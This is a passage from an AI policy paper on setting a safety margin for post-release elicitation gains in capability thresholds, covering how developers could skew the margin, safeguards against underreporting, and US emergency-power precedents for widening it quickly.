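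The result is only as good as the gains that go into it:

| What changes | 90th percentile | Margin | Duties start at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Developers leave out the two largest gains | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| A developer adds ten minor models that gained 1 point each | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Weak retesting finds only half of each gain | 6 | 8 | 52 |
| Weak first tests miss another 5 points on every model | 17 | 16 | 44 |
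| A new technique raises the two largest gains to 25 | 25 | 16 | 44 |

Adding trivial models narrows the margin as much as hiding the large gains does, and nobody has to lie to do it. A rule that counted each family of models once would prevent this. Without the floor, weak retesting would cut the margin in half. Weak first tests widen the margin, because part of what the testers missed shows up later as a gain. Careful developers would then face a wider margin because of other companies' poor work.

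Including a model released last month with year-old models also pulls the margin down, because the newer model has had little time to gain capability. The formula could count only the gain in each model's first six months, which would make the figures comparable but leave out models less than six months old.

Banks have manipulated a formula like this before. LIBOR, an interest rate used in loans and contracts worth trillions of dollars, was an average of what large banks reported they would pay to borrow, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. Traders still persuaded colleagues to skew their answers, and regulators eventually fined banks billions of dollars.

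The law could discourage developers from withholding results by treating each missing result as a gain of 16. Hiding the two largest gains would then raise the margin to 16 instead of lowering it to 10. The higher margin could apply only to the developer that failed to report, so that others aren't punished. An outside team could also retest a random sample of models, which would catch weak testing as well as dishonest reports.

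The last row of the table shows the drawback of the cap, which protects developers from a freak result but also stops the margin from widening fully when a new technique really has made models more dangerous. A model that scored 43 would trigger no duties, and a 25-point gain would take it to 68.

### Widening a margin in an emergency

A sudden jump in elicitation gains calls for a decision within days. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have helped a regulator notice one. It would have let the government order an extra audit after a significant change in risk, and required a verifier that withdrew an earlier finding of adequate safety to assess whether a catastrophe might be imminent. But these provisions would have produced only evidence and recommendations, and would not have widened the margin.

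US law has several emergency powers that could serve as models.

| Power | Who acts | How long it lasts | Later check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting banks' reserve requirements outside the range in law | At least five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors | 180 days, renewable by the same vote | A report to Congress with reasons |
| Banning a new drug that poses an imminent hazard | The Attorney General, after 30 days' notice | Two years, plus one more if a permanent ban is in progress | The ordinary procedure for a permanent ban |
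| Protecting workers from grave danger | OSHA | Six months | Ordinary rulemaking, and the courts |

The emergency power to ban drugs addresses a problem much like elicitation, because chemists can alter a banned molecule faster than officials can ban the new version. It also shows how an emergency measure can outlast the emergency. In February 2018 the government temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-like drugs, and Congress repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in July 2025. By contrast, before the pandemic, courts blocked all or part of five of the six OSHA emergency standards that were challenged.

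Agencies can act quickly when Congress tells them to. In 2020, bank regulators issued rules lowering the small-bank requirement 27 days after Congress ordered the change. The rules took effect before the public commented, and the regulators confirmed them that October. Some EU laws let the Commission adopt an urgent delegated act that applies at once and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act doesn't appear to include that option.

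An emergency power over margins should only allow them to be widened, since an ordinary rule could later narrow a margin that was too wide. The head of the regulator could widen the margin at once, even beyond the cap, after publishing a finding that a particular technique had produced gains larger than the existing margin. A separate team would then have 30 days to reproduce those gains, and the old margin would return if it couldn't.

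An emergency margin has to last long enough for the ordinary procedure to produce a permanent one. Even the brisk timetable for a US rule takes 27 weeks, or 189 days, so a 180-day emergency margin would end nine days too early. Nine months would leave some room for delay. The law could allow one extension if the regulator had already proposed a permanent rule, and cap the total time. The small-bank rule similarly lets a bank that falls short of the requirement use a grace period for up to four quarters in a row, but for no more than eight quarters in any five years.

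Developers would need time too. If the regulator widened the margin from 12 points to 20, duties would start at 40 instead of 48, and a model already on sale with a score of 43 would need safeguards. Its developer could restrict risky uses within days but might need months to improve its security, so the law could set a separate deadline for each duty. The wider margin would come too late for a model whose weights were already public.
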